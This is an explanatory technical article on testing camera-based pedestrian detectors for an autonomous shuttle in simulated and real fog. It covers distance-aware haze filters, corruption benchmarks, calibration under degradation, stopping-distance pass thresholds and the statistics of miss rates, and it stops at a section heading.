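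The formula depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so a short chamber filled with dense fog can reproduce the contrast loss over a longer distance in thinner fog. A pedestrian 15.5 metres away at a visibility of 50 metres keeps 40% of their contrast, just like one 31 metres away at 100 metres. The nearer pedestrian is twice as tall in the image, so the tester should also halve the image's resolution.

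### Distance, colour and lidar

The formula requires a distance for every pixel. Mohamed and Huang compared two ways of estimating it. The first fills the gaps between lidar points and was off by about 5% on average on a standard driving dataset. The second, Depth Pro, uses only the camera image and was off by about 15%. They chose Depth Pro anyway because the first method placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which would let about a quarter of the blue sky's colour show through fog with a visibility of 100 metres. At that visibility, a 15% error in distance makes a pixel look as it would at a visibility of 87 or 118 metres, so a tester shouldn't report the severity of altered images to the nearest metre.

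The haze also needs a realistic colour. Software that samples the colour from a clear sky produces blue fog, but Mohamed and Huang found average haze values close to neutral grey in more than 2,000 real daytime fog images. They keep the haze brightness between 0.64 and 0.86. The exact brightness matters because a coat as bright as the haze disappears against it.

If the vehicle also has a lidar, the tester has to use the same fog density for both sensors. Fog, like rain, creates false lidar points. Mohamed and Huang's software simulates this by moving a point closer to the sensor wherever the fog's echo would be stronger than the object's.

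The basic formula assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere. Some programs add random variation to make it patchy. More complete physical models exist, but they need far more computing. At night, much of the haze's brightness comes from headlights and street lamps, so it varies across the image. The shuttle's tester therefore can't simulate night fog just by darkening a daytime fog image. Drops on the lens need a separate filter.

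### From haze filters to 32 image changes

Distance-aware filters predate the current generation of detectors. In 2018, Pezzementi and colleagues tested several person detectors with common image changes, such as blur, and with two new ones that used the distance to each part of the scene. They measured distance with two side-by-side cameras, then added haze that thickened with distance and blur that depended on where the lens was focused.

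Pezzementi and colleagues measured harm by how far an engineer would have to lower the confidence threshold to detect a given person again, and how many false alarms would result. In the worst images for one detector, MS-CNN, moderate blur or haze raised the necessary false alarm rate by three to five orders of magnitude. A detector that had raised one false alarm per 1,000 images would then raise 1 to 100 per image, too many for use in any vehicle. These were the images with the largest changes, so they show how badly a detector can fail but not how often. The researchers also found that they could sometimes predict robustness to the context-aware changes without the distance data, so simple filters may be good enough for a first screening.

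Lambertenghi and colleagues later compared a much wider range of filters. They went through a ranked list of 2,943 papers until ten in a row added nothing new, which gave them 38 types of image change. They then removed those that altered the scene too much, such as rotations that could turn the road upside down. They also removed zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per image, while the faster of their two simulators produced a new image every 33.3 milliseconds. A slow filter delays the driving software's input, so the car may leave the road because of the delay rather than the blur. The final comparison covered 32 types.

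Their results also allow a rough comparison between filters and weather that the simulator renders as part of the scene. With filters, the steering model DAVE-2 completed 30% of the roads in snow and 54% in fog. In rendered weather the order was reversed, and it completed 35% in snow and 14% in fog. The two experiments used different roads and separately trained copies of DAVE-2, so the filters may not be the only reason for the reversal. Still, a developer who had relied on the filters would have worked on snow first.

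Lambertenghi and colleagues also trained the models further on filtered images. In rendered fog, the overlap score of SegFormer, the pixel-labeling model, rose from 0.365 to 0.520, and DAVE-2 completed 57% of the roads instead of 14%. The extra training included streets and roads new to the models, and their scores in clear weather rose too, so the filters probably don't account for all of the improvement.

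### An open tool

The software company Kitware publishes the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source collection of dozens of image changes, including haze, sensor noise and lens distortion. Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* describes a routine in which the user loads a model and a dataset, applies a change at a range of strengths, runs the model at each strength and looks at how the results change.

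The haze filter accepts a strength, a map of distances and a sky colour. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* recommends it for early screening and states that it "does not attempt full atmospheric physics". By default, the filter treats every pixel as equally distant and uses the image's average colour as the sky colour. NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations* explains that these defaults only lower the image's contrast. A tester who copies the documentation's shortest example will therefore produce this uniform overlay.

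The longer demonstration uses a distance map that decreases evenly from top to bottom of the image. This is reasonable for its example, an aerial photograph of a street, but in a view from a car it would put more fog on a nearby pedestrian's head than on their feet. The strength setting also isn't in metres of visibility. To find the value that matches 100 metres of visibility, a tester can photograph a black and white board at a known distance, apply the filter and measure how much contrast is left.

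The demonstration also scores the detector against its own output on the clear image, which was 5 people, 15 cars, a motorcycle and 2 trucks, so the score without haze is 1.0 by design. This measures the detector's consistency, not its accuracy, because a person it missed in the clear image can never count as a miss. For a safety case, the tester should use human labels instead. According to NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, even a consistent advantage of one model over another needs checking against operational data before deployment.

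### Do artificial conditions predict real ones?

Early studies disagreed about whether artificial corruptions can predict performance under natural distortions. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) proposed a varied set of them as a useful approximation. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) and found "often little to no transfer" of robustness from artificial to natural shifts.

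Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether models' scores on artificially corrupted street scenes predict their scores on real degraded ones. They took models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of city images in ordinary weather, and scored them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle of five strengths, then on ACDC images of real bad weather and darkness. A correlation of 1 would mean that the artificial scores predict the real ones perfectly. The last column is the square of the correlation.

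| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

The study lists 26 combinations of model design and size for Cityscapes. With a sample of that size, the 95% interval for the fog correlation runs from about 0 to 0.65, so the true relationship could be moderate or absent. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, although this may be partly due to chance.

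The result for fog may be weak because the ImageNet-C filter lays a cloud pattern over the picture without regard to distance, much like the grey overlay. Software that uses distances may do better, and Agnihotri and colleagues plan to test such corruptions. The weak result for night is even less surprising, because the brightness filter makes images brighter.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions can replace real images for comparing models. That may be reasonable for a researcher who wants to know which of 26 designs is generally more robust, but a safety case needs more than a ranking. Even a perfect correlation between results on artificial and real images would not give the miss rate in real fog.

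The 2020 and 2025 findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) correlated raw scores, and a strong model tends to score well on everything. Taori and colleagues (2020) asked whether a model did better on natural shifts than its ordinary accuracy would predict. If training a detector on artificial fog raises its score on artificial fog by ten points, the 2025 correlations don't show that its score in real fog will rise too, and the 2020 result is a reason to doubt it.

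Artificial fog that looks right to people can still differ from real fog in ways that affect a detector. In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog images to those of an established method 93% of the time. But detectors trained on the preferred images and then fine-tuned on real fog with the usual settings kept biases from the artificial images that lowered their scores on real ones. A tenfold higher learning rate during fine-tuning reduced the harm.

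### Generative models and label errors

Generative image models can follow a written instruction to make a clear photograph look rainy or snowy. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) compared four of these models with two libraries of conventional filters. Each method altered the same 40 clear driving photographs to show fog, rain, snow and night. Three vision-language models judged whether the new conditions looked convincing and whether the rest of the scene had stayed the same. The table shows how often these three models accepted images from the best generative model, Qwen, and from the filters.

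| Condition | Real photographs | Qwen | Conventional filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 99.2% | 97.5% | 61.7% and 64.2% |
| Rain | 93.3% | 93.3% | 19% or less |
| Snow | 91.7% | 92.5% | 19% or less |
| Night | 100% | 95.8% | 12.5% and 15.8% |

Qwen's images seem as realistic as real photographs, but the comparison overstates their realism. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of all the altered images, so it may have detected flaws that the other two missed. No human checked the judgements. Realistic images may also show unusually heavy weather, which makes a judge's decision easier but means the tester is testing at the wrong severity.

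The two kinds of method fail differently. For one of the filter libraries, 97.5% of the rejections were purely because the weather looked unreal, while two thirds of Qwen's were purely because the scene had changed. The judges rejected about 5% of Qwen's images, so roughly 3.5% of the judgements were rejections purely for a changed scene.

That is a serious error rate for a safety test, because the tester reuses the labels from the clear image. If the generative model paints over a pedestrian, the label remains, and a detector that correctly reports nobody gets a miss. If this happens to a share *e* of the people, and the detector's true miss rate is *m*, then

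measured miss rate = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *m*

With *e* at 3.5% and a true miss rate of 2%, the measured miss rate would be 5.4%. Even a perfect detector would appear to miss 3.5% of people, so the test could never show that a detector meets a limit of 0.1%. The test can also understate the miss rate if the model redraws a faint pedestrian more clearly than they would appear in real fog.

Generative models may be especially likely to lose pedestrians when they alter street scenes. In *DILLEMA* (2025), human evaluators checked scenes altered by such a model. The published percentages imply that the model preserved the road in 92 of 93 cases and pedestrians in 11 of 13. With only 13 pedestrian cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), an image editor that should have changed only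 the weather also moved and recoloured vehicles. If the label stays at a moved vehicle's old position, a correct detection counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

Generated video can also be incoherent from one frame to the next, according to reports included in the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). This alone could make a tracker lose a pedestrian. The loss in accuracy can be small. In *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), refining a scene with a video model reduced the overlap between detected and true lanes only from 52.11 to 50.96. *SceneCrafter* (2025) ran existing perception models on generated driving images and found that they behaved much as they did on real ones. This suggests that generated images don't confuse detectors merely by being generated, but generated fog could still be easier or harder for them than real fog.

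Software can remove some bad edits. In *HorizonWeaver* (2026), a vision-language model checks for unrealistic changes to individual objects, and a second check compares edges before and after the edit to find removed objects. An edge check would work poorly for fog added to a whole scene because real fog also erases edges. For weather, a person should compare a random sample of the altered images with the originals, pedestrian by pedestrian, and the tester should report the share of wrong labels along with the miss rate.

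### Checking artificial fog against a real sample

Before relying on artificial fog, the shuttle's tester can compare it with a small sample of real fog on the route. On a closed stretch of road, the tester records dummies at marked positions in clear weather, then again on several foggy mornings with a visibility meter running. Because the positions are marked, the tester can label the dummies even when fog hides them. The tester then adds artificial fog to the clear recordings at the visibilities the meter measured.

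The first check is whether the degraded images share basic properties with real ones, such as contrast at each distance. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusted artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those in real weather. The measure used for the comparison has to respond to weather. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026), a general-purpose image model gave pictures in different weather similarity scores that were too high because the pictures contained the same objects. Passing this check makes the severity plausible, but as *CrowdCC* acknowledges, it doesn't establish that results carry over to real weather.

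For that, the tester has to run the detector on both sets and compare the misses at each distance. Suppose the foggy mornings had visibilities between 80 and 150 metres and gave these results:

| Distance | Missed in real fog | Missed in artificial fog |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 20–30 m | 9 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| 30–40 m | 31 of 100 | 17 of 100 |

Between 30 and 40 metres, the detector's miss rate is 14 percentage points higher in real fog than in artificial fog, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 26 points. The artificial fog is too easy there, and the shuttle needs about 31 metres to stop, so this range matters most. Between 20 and 30 metres, the miss rates look almost the same, but the interval runs from 7 points lower in real fog to 9 points higher. Narrowing it to two points either way would take about 1,500 independent encounters at that distance in each kind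 of fog. Comparing the same dummy in the same position in both kinds of fog usually reduces that number.

The detector may miss different dummies in real and artificial fog even when the miss rates are equal, so the tester should also check which ones it missed. In the last row, chance would put about five of the 17 artificial misses among the 31 real ones. If 15 of the 17 match, the artificial fog reproduces about half of the real failures and adds few false ones. If only five match, the detector is failing for different reasons in the two kinds of fog, and the agreement at shorter distances may be a coincidence. The tester should check the unmatched real failures for effects the software leaves out, such as moisture on the lens or a bright halo around a headlight, and compare false alarms in the same way.

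The tester can then state the range in which the artificial test is valid: "For this camera and this version of the detector, in daylight fog with a visibility of 80 to 150 metres, the miss rate for people 10 to 30 metres away may be up to nine percentage points higher than in the artificial test." Outside that range, a failure in artificial fog is still a reason to investigate, but a pass is not evidence of safety. The statement also can't be relied on after developers retrain the detector, particularly if they use fog from the same software, since the detector may then have learned to handle that fog but not real fog.

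## Measuring the loss and setting a pass threshold

Once the shuttle's tester has realistic foggy images, they have to score the detector's output and decide what score is good enough. An average over many stressors is the least useful score for safety, because one bad condition hardly changes it. A curve of misses against visibility is better. The tester should base the pass threshold on how far away the shuttle has to recognise a pedestrian in order to stop, and on how often it may miss one at that distance.

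### Mean corruption error

For each type of damage in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, as a percentage:

corruption error = Σ (model's error at severity *s*) ÷ Σ (AlexNet's error at severity *s*)

The relative version measures how much accuracy each model loses, by first subtracting its error on clean images:

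relative corruption error = Σ (model's error at *s* − model's clean error) ÷ Σ (AlexNet's error at *s* − AlexNet's clean error)

The table applies both formulas to ResNet-50, using AlexNet's error rates from *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). The last two columns can be calculated from the others and the two models' error rates on clean images.

| Damage | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's actual error | Relative corruption error |
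|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% | 64 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% | 79 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% | 104 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6% | 85 | 55% | 147 |
| Frosted glass | 82.6% | 89 | 74% | 127 |

ResNet-50 has a worse corruption error for elastic distortion than for Gaussian noise, even though it makes far fewer mistakes on the distorted images. This is because corruption error is measured relative to AlexNet, which handles distortion fairly well. A safety case therefore needs the actual error rate. Relative corruption error can mislead even more because it counts only the errors added by corruption, so a model that is wrong on 90% of both clean and corrupted images gets a perfect score of zero.

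If ResNet-50's corruption error in fog rose from 66 to 96, it would misclassify 79% of foggy images instead of 54%, but its mean corruption error (mCE) would rise only from 76.7 to 78.7. The mean also gives JPEG compression the same weight as fog, regardless of where the system will operate.

A tester can avoid this dilution by reporting the worst result across all conditions in the domain. The worst of many results is partly bad luck, though, so the tester should measure that condition again with new data before deciding how bad it is.

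### Curves of performance against severity

A curve shows where performance starts to fall and how steeply. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes this kind of test for drone detectors, with ten levels of fog and separate results for small, medium and large drones. For the shuttle, the equivalent is a separate curve for each distance to the pedestrian.

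The vertical axis should be the miss rate. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), detectors trained only on clear images missed many more drones as the fog thickened, while their precision was less closely related to fog density. A curve of precision alone could therefore make fog look less harmful than it is.

A plot of accuracy in fog should show visibility in metres on the horizontal axis. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added distance-aware fog to 1,000 photographs at eight visibilities from 250 metres down to 1.95 metres. They asked five small vision-language models to identify an object in a red box from four options. One model, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on clean images and 97% at a visibility of 62.5 metres. Its accuracy fell to 74% at 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 metres, and 25% at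 3.9 metres, which is the same as guessing.

Fauzan and Surya also tested the models on the ImageNet-C version of fog. Judging by the contrast left in the images, its five levels matched typical visibilities of 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 metres. Accuracy stayed within five percentage points of its clean value at all five levels, so a tester who used only these would have seen little change and missed the collapse. The levels were also inconsistent across photographs, and visibility fell at every step from level one to level five in only 52% of them.

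These distances are approximate because software estimated the depth of each scene. Fauzan and Surya also define visibility by 2% of the original contrast, so their 55 metres is about 42 metres on the 5% scale that BSI uses. For the shuttle, the tester should keep thickening the fog until the detector clearly fails, even if visibility drops below the 50 metres in the original plan. Without that result, the tester can't tell how close the domain limit is to the point where detection collapses.

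A single limit on severity may not suit every situation. *When and How Severely* (2026), which tests driving models with sensor noise, found a single noise limit too strict for four of six scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario. It also proposes a cap on the share of severe outcomes, because two kinds of noise can cause the same average error but very different numbers of dangerous errors.

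### The point of first failure

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, reduce each curve to one number. They strengthen a filter in steps of 2.5% until the detector names a different class or its box moves too far. The filter strength at that point is the image's first failure coefficient. The score is the average coefficient over all images, and a higher score means the detector tolerates a stronger filter before it fails.

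They used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from the COCO collection, with seven filters. Over all seven conditions, Faster R-CNN scored 71.9%, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. The overall scores of the two YOLO models are almost the same, but each varies widely between conditions:

| Condition | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
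| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |

Pettersen and Zhu suggest using the average as a safety limit. Faster R-CNN's average in fog is 70%, so they consider it dangerous to rely on the detector in fog above that strength. But the average would also be 70% if half the images failed at 40% and the other half never failed, in which case the detector would fail on half the images before the fog reached the limit. A better limit is the strength at which the first few per cent of images fail. Somebody also has to convert the limit into metres of visibility, as Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge.

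The measure also has a more basic weakness. Like the score in NRTK's haze demonstration, it compares the detector with its own output on the clean image, so a pedestrian it misses in both images doesn't count against it. The experiment also counted only the object that the detector recognised best, so a detector could lose a pedestrian and keep its full score as long as it still found the bus behind them. Comparing the output with human labels for every person would solve both problems.

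Detection may also not get steadily worse as severity increases. Suppose a detector fails at 20% rain, works again at 30% and fails at every strength from 60% up. A search that climbs in small steps returns 20%. A faster search that starts at 50%, where the detector works, and then tests only higher strengths returns 60%. Pettersen and Zhu used the slow search because they didn't know whether failures increased steadily with severity. In their snow images, the detectors' confidence dropped sharply at the first step and then rose again, which they attribute to the filter. The low snow scores may therefore reflect the effects of the filter more than those of snow.

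In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu used 100 images of real tracks to test four versions of a detector that finds cones for an autonomous racing car. The original scored 83.9% overall. Extra training on artificial bad weather and lighting raised this to 89.6%, but two further rounds of training lowered it slightly. The best version improved from 65% to 92.5% in sun flare, but every retrained version scored below the original's 72.4% in snow, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have released a detector that was worse in those conditions.

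### A threshold from the stopping distance

None of these scores has a natural pass mark. A stopping distance provides one, because a car that recognises an obstacle any later can't stop in time. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, use this idea in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They drive a simulated car towards a stop sign at 48.29 kilometres per hour (30 mph) and ask whether five detectors recognise the sign confidently before the car reaches its stopping distance. With speed in kilometres per hour, that distance in metres is

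speed × reaction time ÷ 3.6 + speed² ÷ (250 × friction)

With a reaction time of one second, the car travels 13.4 metres before it brakes. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.75, braking takes another 12.4 metres, for a total of 25.8 metres. On wet asphalt, with a coefficient of 0.25, braking takes 37.3 metres, for a total of 50.7 metres.

Passing requires the average confidence of the five detectors to reach 0.75 by the stopping distance and stay there. Three detectors with a confidence of 1 would give an average of only 0.6 if the other two detected nothing, so at least four have to recognise the sign. The average has to stay at 0.75 or above because a car might release its brakes if the sign seemed to disappear.

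Vassilev and colleagues first ran 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain and fog with two sun angles and four degrees of occlusion. They then ran 1,056 harsher ones. Many scenarios passed. Fog and a low sun did the most harm. The table shows some of the failures they describe in detail.

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally stays above 0.75 |
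|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, ambulance partly hides the sign | About 0 | About 13.5 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Clouds, rain, fog and low light, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Extreme rain, fog and low sun, tree partly hides the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the first scene, the car recognises the sign at about the distance it covers during its reaction time, so it reaches the sign almost without braking. The ambulance also seems to cause most of the delay in the next two scenes, since adding night, rain and fog shortens the recognition distance by only another metre or two. These are selected cases, so they show how the detectors can fail but not how often.

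Vassilev and colleagues set a lenient threshold for rain by using a dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres in every run. If a car on the wet road in their example recognises the sign at exactly 25.55 metres, it passes the test but has only about 12 metres left for braking, so it drives past the sign at about 40 kilometres per hour. Their wet-road friction value is pessimistic for rain alone, but even a value of 0.5 gives a stopping distance of 32 metres.

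They also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 25 mph, the detectors had not detected the sign by the stopping distance of about 19 metres, and their confidence became high only at about 13 metres. At 10 mph, their confidence was high from 28 metres to 12, then dropped to about 0.15 at 10 metres before recovering just outside the stopping distance. A test that checked confidence only once, at 20 metres, would have missed this drop.

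Under the equivalent rule for the shuttle, the detector has to find a pedestrian before the shuttle is 31 metres away and keep detecting them. The tester has to recalculate this distance for a wet road.

### From tolerable harm to a miss rate

The stopping distance determines when a late detection counts as a miss. The maker has to decide how much harm it is willing to accept before it can decide how many misses are acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that under ISO 21448, a developer likewise first defines an acceptable level of remaining risk and then derives a target for the tests.

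*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) sets a pass threshold for cars that follow other cars on a motorway. It calculates the crash rate by multiplying the rate of severe misses by the share of time in which a miss would cause a crash. That share is 19.9% in drone recordings of German motorways. If one severe crash per 100,000 hours is acceptable, which is slightly worse than the human rate of one per 130,000, the car's perception can have at most one severe miss per 20,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 60,000 hours without a severe miss. The paper also tested an academic lidar detector, which had three severe misses in 1.4 hours of recordings.

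For the shuttle in fog, the formula is

highest acceptable miss rate = tolerable deaths per hour ÷ (encounters per hour × deaths per missed encounter)

Suppose the maker starts from the EU's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours and allows a quarter of that for pedestrians missed in fog. If 0.5% of the shuttle's operating hours are foggy, it may cause at most five such deaths per million foggy hours. Suppose also that it has to brake for a pedestrian once every five foggy hours. One miss in ten leads to a collision, because most people get out of the way, and one collision in ten is fatal. Under these assumptions, a shuttle that missed everyone would kill 2,000 people per million foggy hours. To keep deaths to five, it may miss at most 0.25% of the pedestrians it has to brake for. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 1,200 encounters without a miss.

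If the shuttle also uses radar to detect pedestrians, and fails to brake only when both sensors miss a pedestrian, each sensor may miss 5% of pedestrians, because 5% of 5% is 0.25%. This holds only if the sensors' misses in fog are independent, which the tester has to check.

These limits are per encounter. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) goes further and sets a limit per image, for a sign detector in an emergency braking system that confirms a sign only after enough detections. If the shuttle confirms a pedestrian after three detections in ten images, and the misses are independent, its camera could miss the person in almost half the images and still meet the 5% limit. But if fog hides the same people in all ten images, a camera with the same miss rate per image would miss almost half the pedestrians.

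The maker has to choose several of these inputs, and the acceptable miss rate is sensitive to them. If one missed encounter in 20 were fatal instead of one in 100, the rate would be five times lower. The safety case should therefore give the source of every input, so that an assessor can repeat the calculation with different values.

### Pass, fail or undetermined

A measured miss rate below 5% doesn't prove that the true rate is below 5%. For each condition, the tester should compare the 5% limit with a range for the true rate, as in these invented results for the shuttle's camera. Each end of the range is a one-sided 95% bound.

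| Condition | Missed encounters | Range for the true miss rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3 of 300 | 0.3–2.6% | Pass |
| Fog, 100 m | 12 of 300 | 2.3–6.4% | Undetermined |
| Fog, 50 m | 48 of 300 | 13–20% | Fail |
| Rain at night | 0 of 40 | 0–7.2% | Undetermined |

The camera missed no one in rain at night, but 40 encounters are too few for it to pass. The result is undetermined, which means the tester needs more data. Until then, the safety case can't rely on the camera in that condition.

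A test's result can depend on what the tester counts as an independent trial. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines whether a performance target for a lidar detector, set in one condition, still holds in others. Most comparisons gave a clear yes or no when each frame counted as an independent trial, but almost none did when each whole sequence counted as one. According to the paper, its target limits only wrong detections, and missed objects need a second target because they can be more dangerous.

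A shortage of data can also dominate a risk estimate. *The missing link* works through an example in which a lidar detector has to find a stopped car ahead. The vehicle crashes only if the detector misses the car in at least 14 of up to 55 frames.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate, 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
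| Chance of at least 14 misses, at that bound | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |
| Share of the estimated risk | 11% | 89% |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the driving, and the detector did slightly better in them, yet they account for most of the estimated risk because the sample is small. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same 4.5% miss rate, their share of the risk would fall to about 1%. The easiest way to improve this safety case is therefore to record more crowded scenes. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, who developed it, warn that this is wrong for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame.

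The shuttle has to pass in every condition, such as all 11 pairwise tests. The tester doesn't need a stricter confidence level. If one condition is truly above the limit, the shuttle has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all 11.

The danger is that a good detector fails by bad luck. Suppose its true miss rate is 1% in every condition. It has a 55% chance of getting through 60 encounters without a miss, but only about a 1 in 760 chance of doing so in all 11 tests. If the tester instead plans 286 encounters per test and allows up to eight misses, a pass still shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, and the good detector passes all 11 tests about 97% of the time. The tester has to choose these numbers in advance, because adding encounters until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

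### Confidence scores under stress

Detectors discard boxes below a confidence threshold, and the NIST test uses confidence as its pass mark. Both uses assume that confidence means the same thing in fog as in clear weather. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. To calculate it, a tester groups the model's answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

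In the thickest fog that Fauzan and Surya used, all five models did no better than guessing, with about a quarter of their answers right. Four of them still had an average confidence between 68% and 84%. Qwen3-VL-2B's calibration error was 0.56. Asking it to state its confidence in words didn't help, since it gave an average of 90%. The fifth model's confidence fell with its accuracy but was too low even in light fog.

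In light fog, confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well. At a visibility of 62.5 metres, a right answer from Qwen3-VL-2B had a 98% chance of getting a higher confidence than a wrong one. At 1.95 metres, the chance was 53%, barely above the 50% expected from random scores. Raising the confidence threshold can't fix this, because even among answers with at least 90% confidence in thick fog or simulated murky water, three of the models were right only 45% to 50% of the time.

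The models did better when one of the answers was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At 7.8 metres, four of the five models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions. The wording mattered. Qwen3-VL-2B chose this answer 85% of the time but a plain "I don't know" only 53% of the time. The fifth model chose the longer answer for 96% of the clean images, even though they were clear enough to answer the question.

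Accuracy on yes-or-no questions hid the failure in another way. Fauzan and Surya asked the models twice about each boxed object, once naming the right category and once naming a wrong one. In the thickest fog, the models answered "no" to almost everything. They were still about 50% accurate because "no" was the right answer to half the questions, but a pedestrian detector that behaved this way would have a miss rate of nearly 100%.

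These are small general-purpose models, and a dedicated pedestrian detector may behave differently. The shuttle's tester can find out by measuring calibration separately at each visibility level. If the threshold was right in clear weather but causes the detector to miss too many people in fog, the developers can lower it and accept more false alarms. They then have to repeat the tests in every condition, including clear weather.

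### Tuning to the stress test

A stress test loses its value once developers train for it. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't want researchers to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, so they provide four others for use during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and oversaturated colours.

Changing the severity alone can reveal that a detector was tuned to the test. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) trained separate detectors for different densities of fog, and each generally performed best in fog about as dense as the fog it was trained on. If the shuttle's developers know that the test uses a visibility of exactly 100 metres, they can produce a detector that does best at that distance and worse at 75. The retrained cone detectors may have the same problem, because their extra training covered the same seven conditions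 as the test.

Training on fog can still make a detector safer in fog, but the tester has to measure the improvement on recordings the developers didn't use. The tester can give the developers one set of foggy recordings and keep another sealed, with different mornings, streets, clothing and visibility levels. If the miss rate is 3% on the developers' set and 9% on the sealed one, the detector has probably overfitted to the developers' set.

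Even a sealed test becomes less reliable when a team can retake it. Suppose a team submits ten versions of a detector that all miss slightly more than 5% of pedestrians, and the tester uses new encounters each time. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should therefore report in the safety case how many versions it tested, and the tester should test the successful one again on new data.

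Reusing the same sealed recordings is worse, because the developers learn something about them from each result. The tester can slow this by reporting only pass or fail for each condition. But to fix a failure, developers usually need to see the images involved, and once they have trained on those or similar images, the tester has to record new ones.

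## What to do when a system fails, and whether it notices

In the invented results above, the shuttle's camera missed 48 of 300 pedestrians in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. The maker can retrain the detector on degraded images or add a different kind of sensor, which may improve perception in fog. It can also narrow the operating domain, or have the vehicle detect when its perception has become unreliable and do something safer, such as slow down. The vehicle will probably need this detection whatever else the maker does, because some fog is too thick for any camera, and a rule against driving in fog works only if the vehicle recognises fog. The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance is about the system's ability to detect degraded perception.

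| Response | Main cost | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on degraded data | Recording and labelling, possible losses in other conditions | Every condition, including clear weather |
| Add a different kind of sensor | Hardware in every vehicle, software to combine the signals | All sensors together under each stressor, and false alarms |
| Narrow the operating domain | Lost service | Recognition of the boundary, and perception while leaving |
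| Detect degradation and fall back | Needless stops and warnings | Missed degradation, false alarms, warning time, and the fallback itself |

### Retraining on degraded data

Retraining needs no new hardware, and a manufacturer can send the retrained model to vehicles already on the road. It can also help a great deal, as it did for the steering model DAVE-2 in simulated fog.

Pettersen and Zhu's retrained cone detectors got better in sun flare and worse in snow, so after retraining, the maker has to repeat even the tests that the old version passed. For the shuttle, 11 pairwise tests with 286 encounters each come to 3,146 encounters per version. Replaying recordings costs little, but making new ones is expensive, and the maker needs them once the developers have learned too much from the old ones.

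Drivers usually hear about retraining only in general terms. Tesla's release notes for August 2026, listed in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), mention an upgraded vision network that improves understanding in low-visibility scenes. The entry has no figures, so an owner can't tell how much the update helps in fog or whether anything got worse.

### Adding a different kind of sensor

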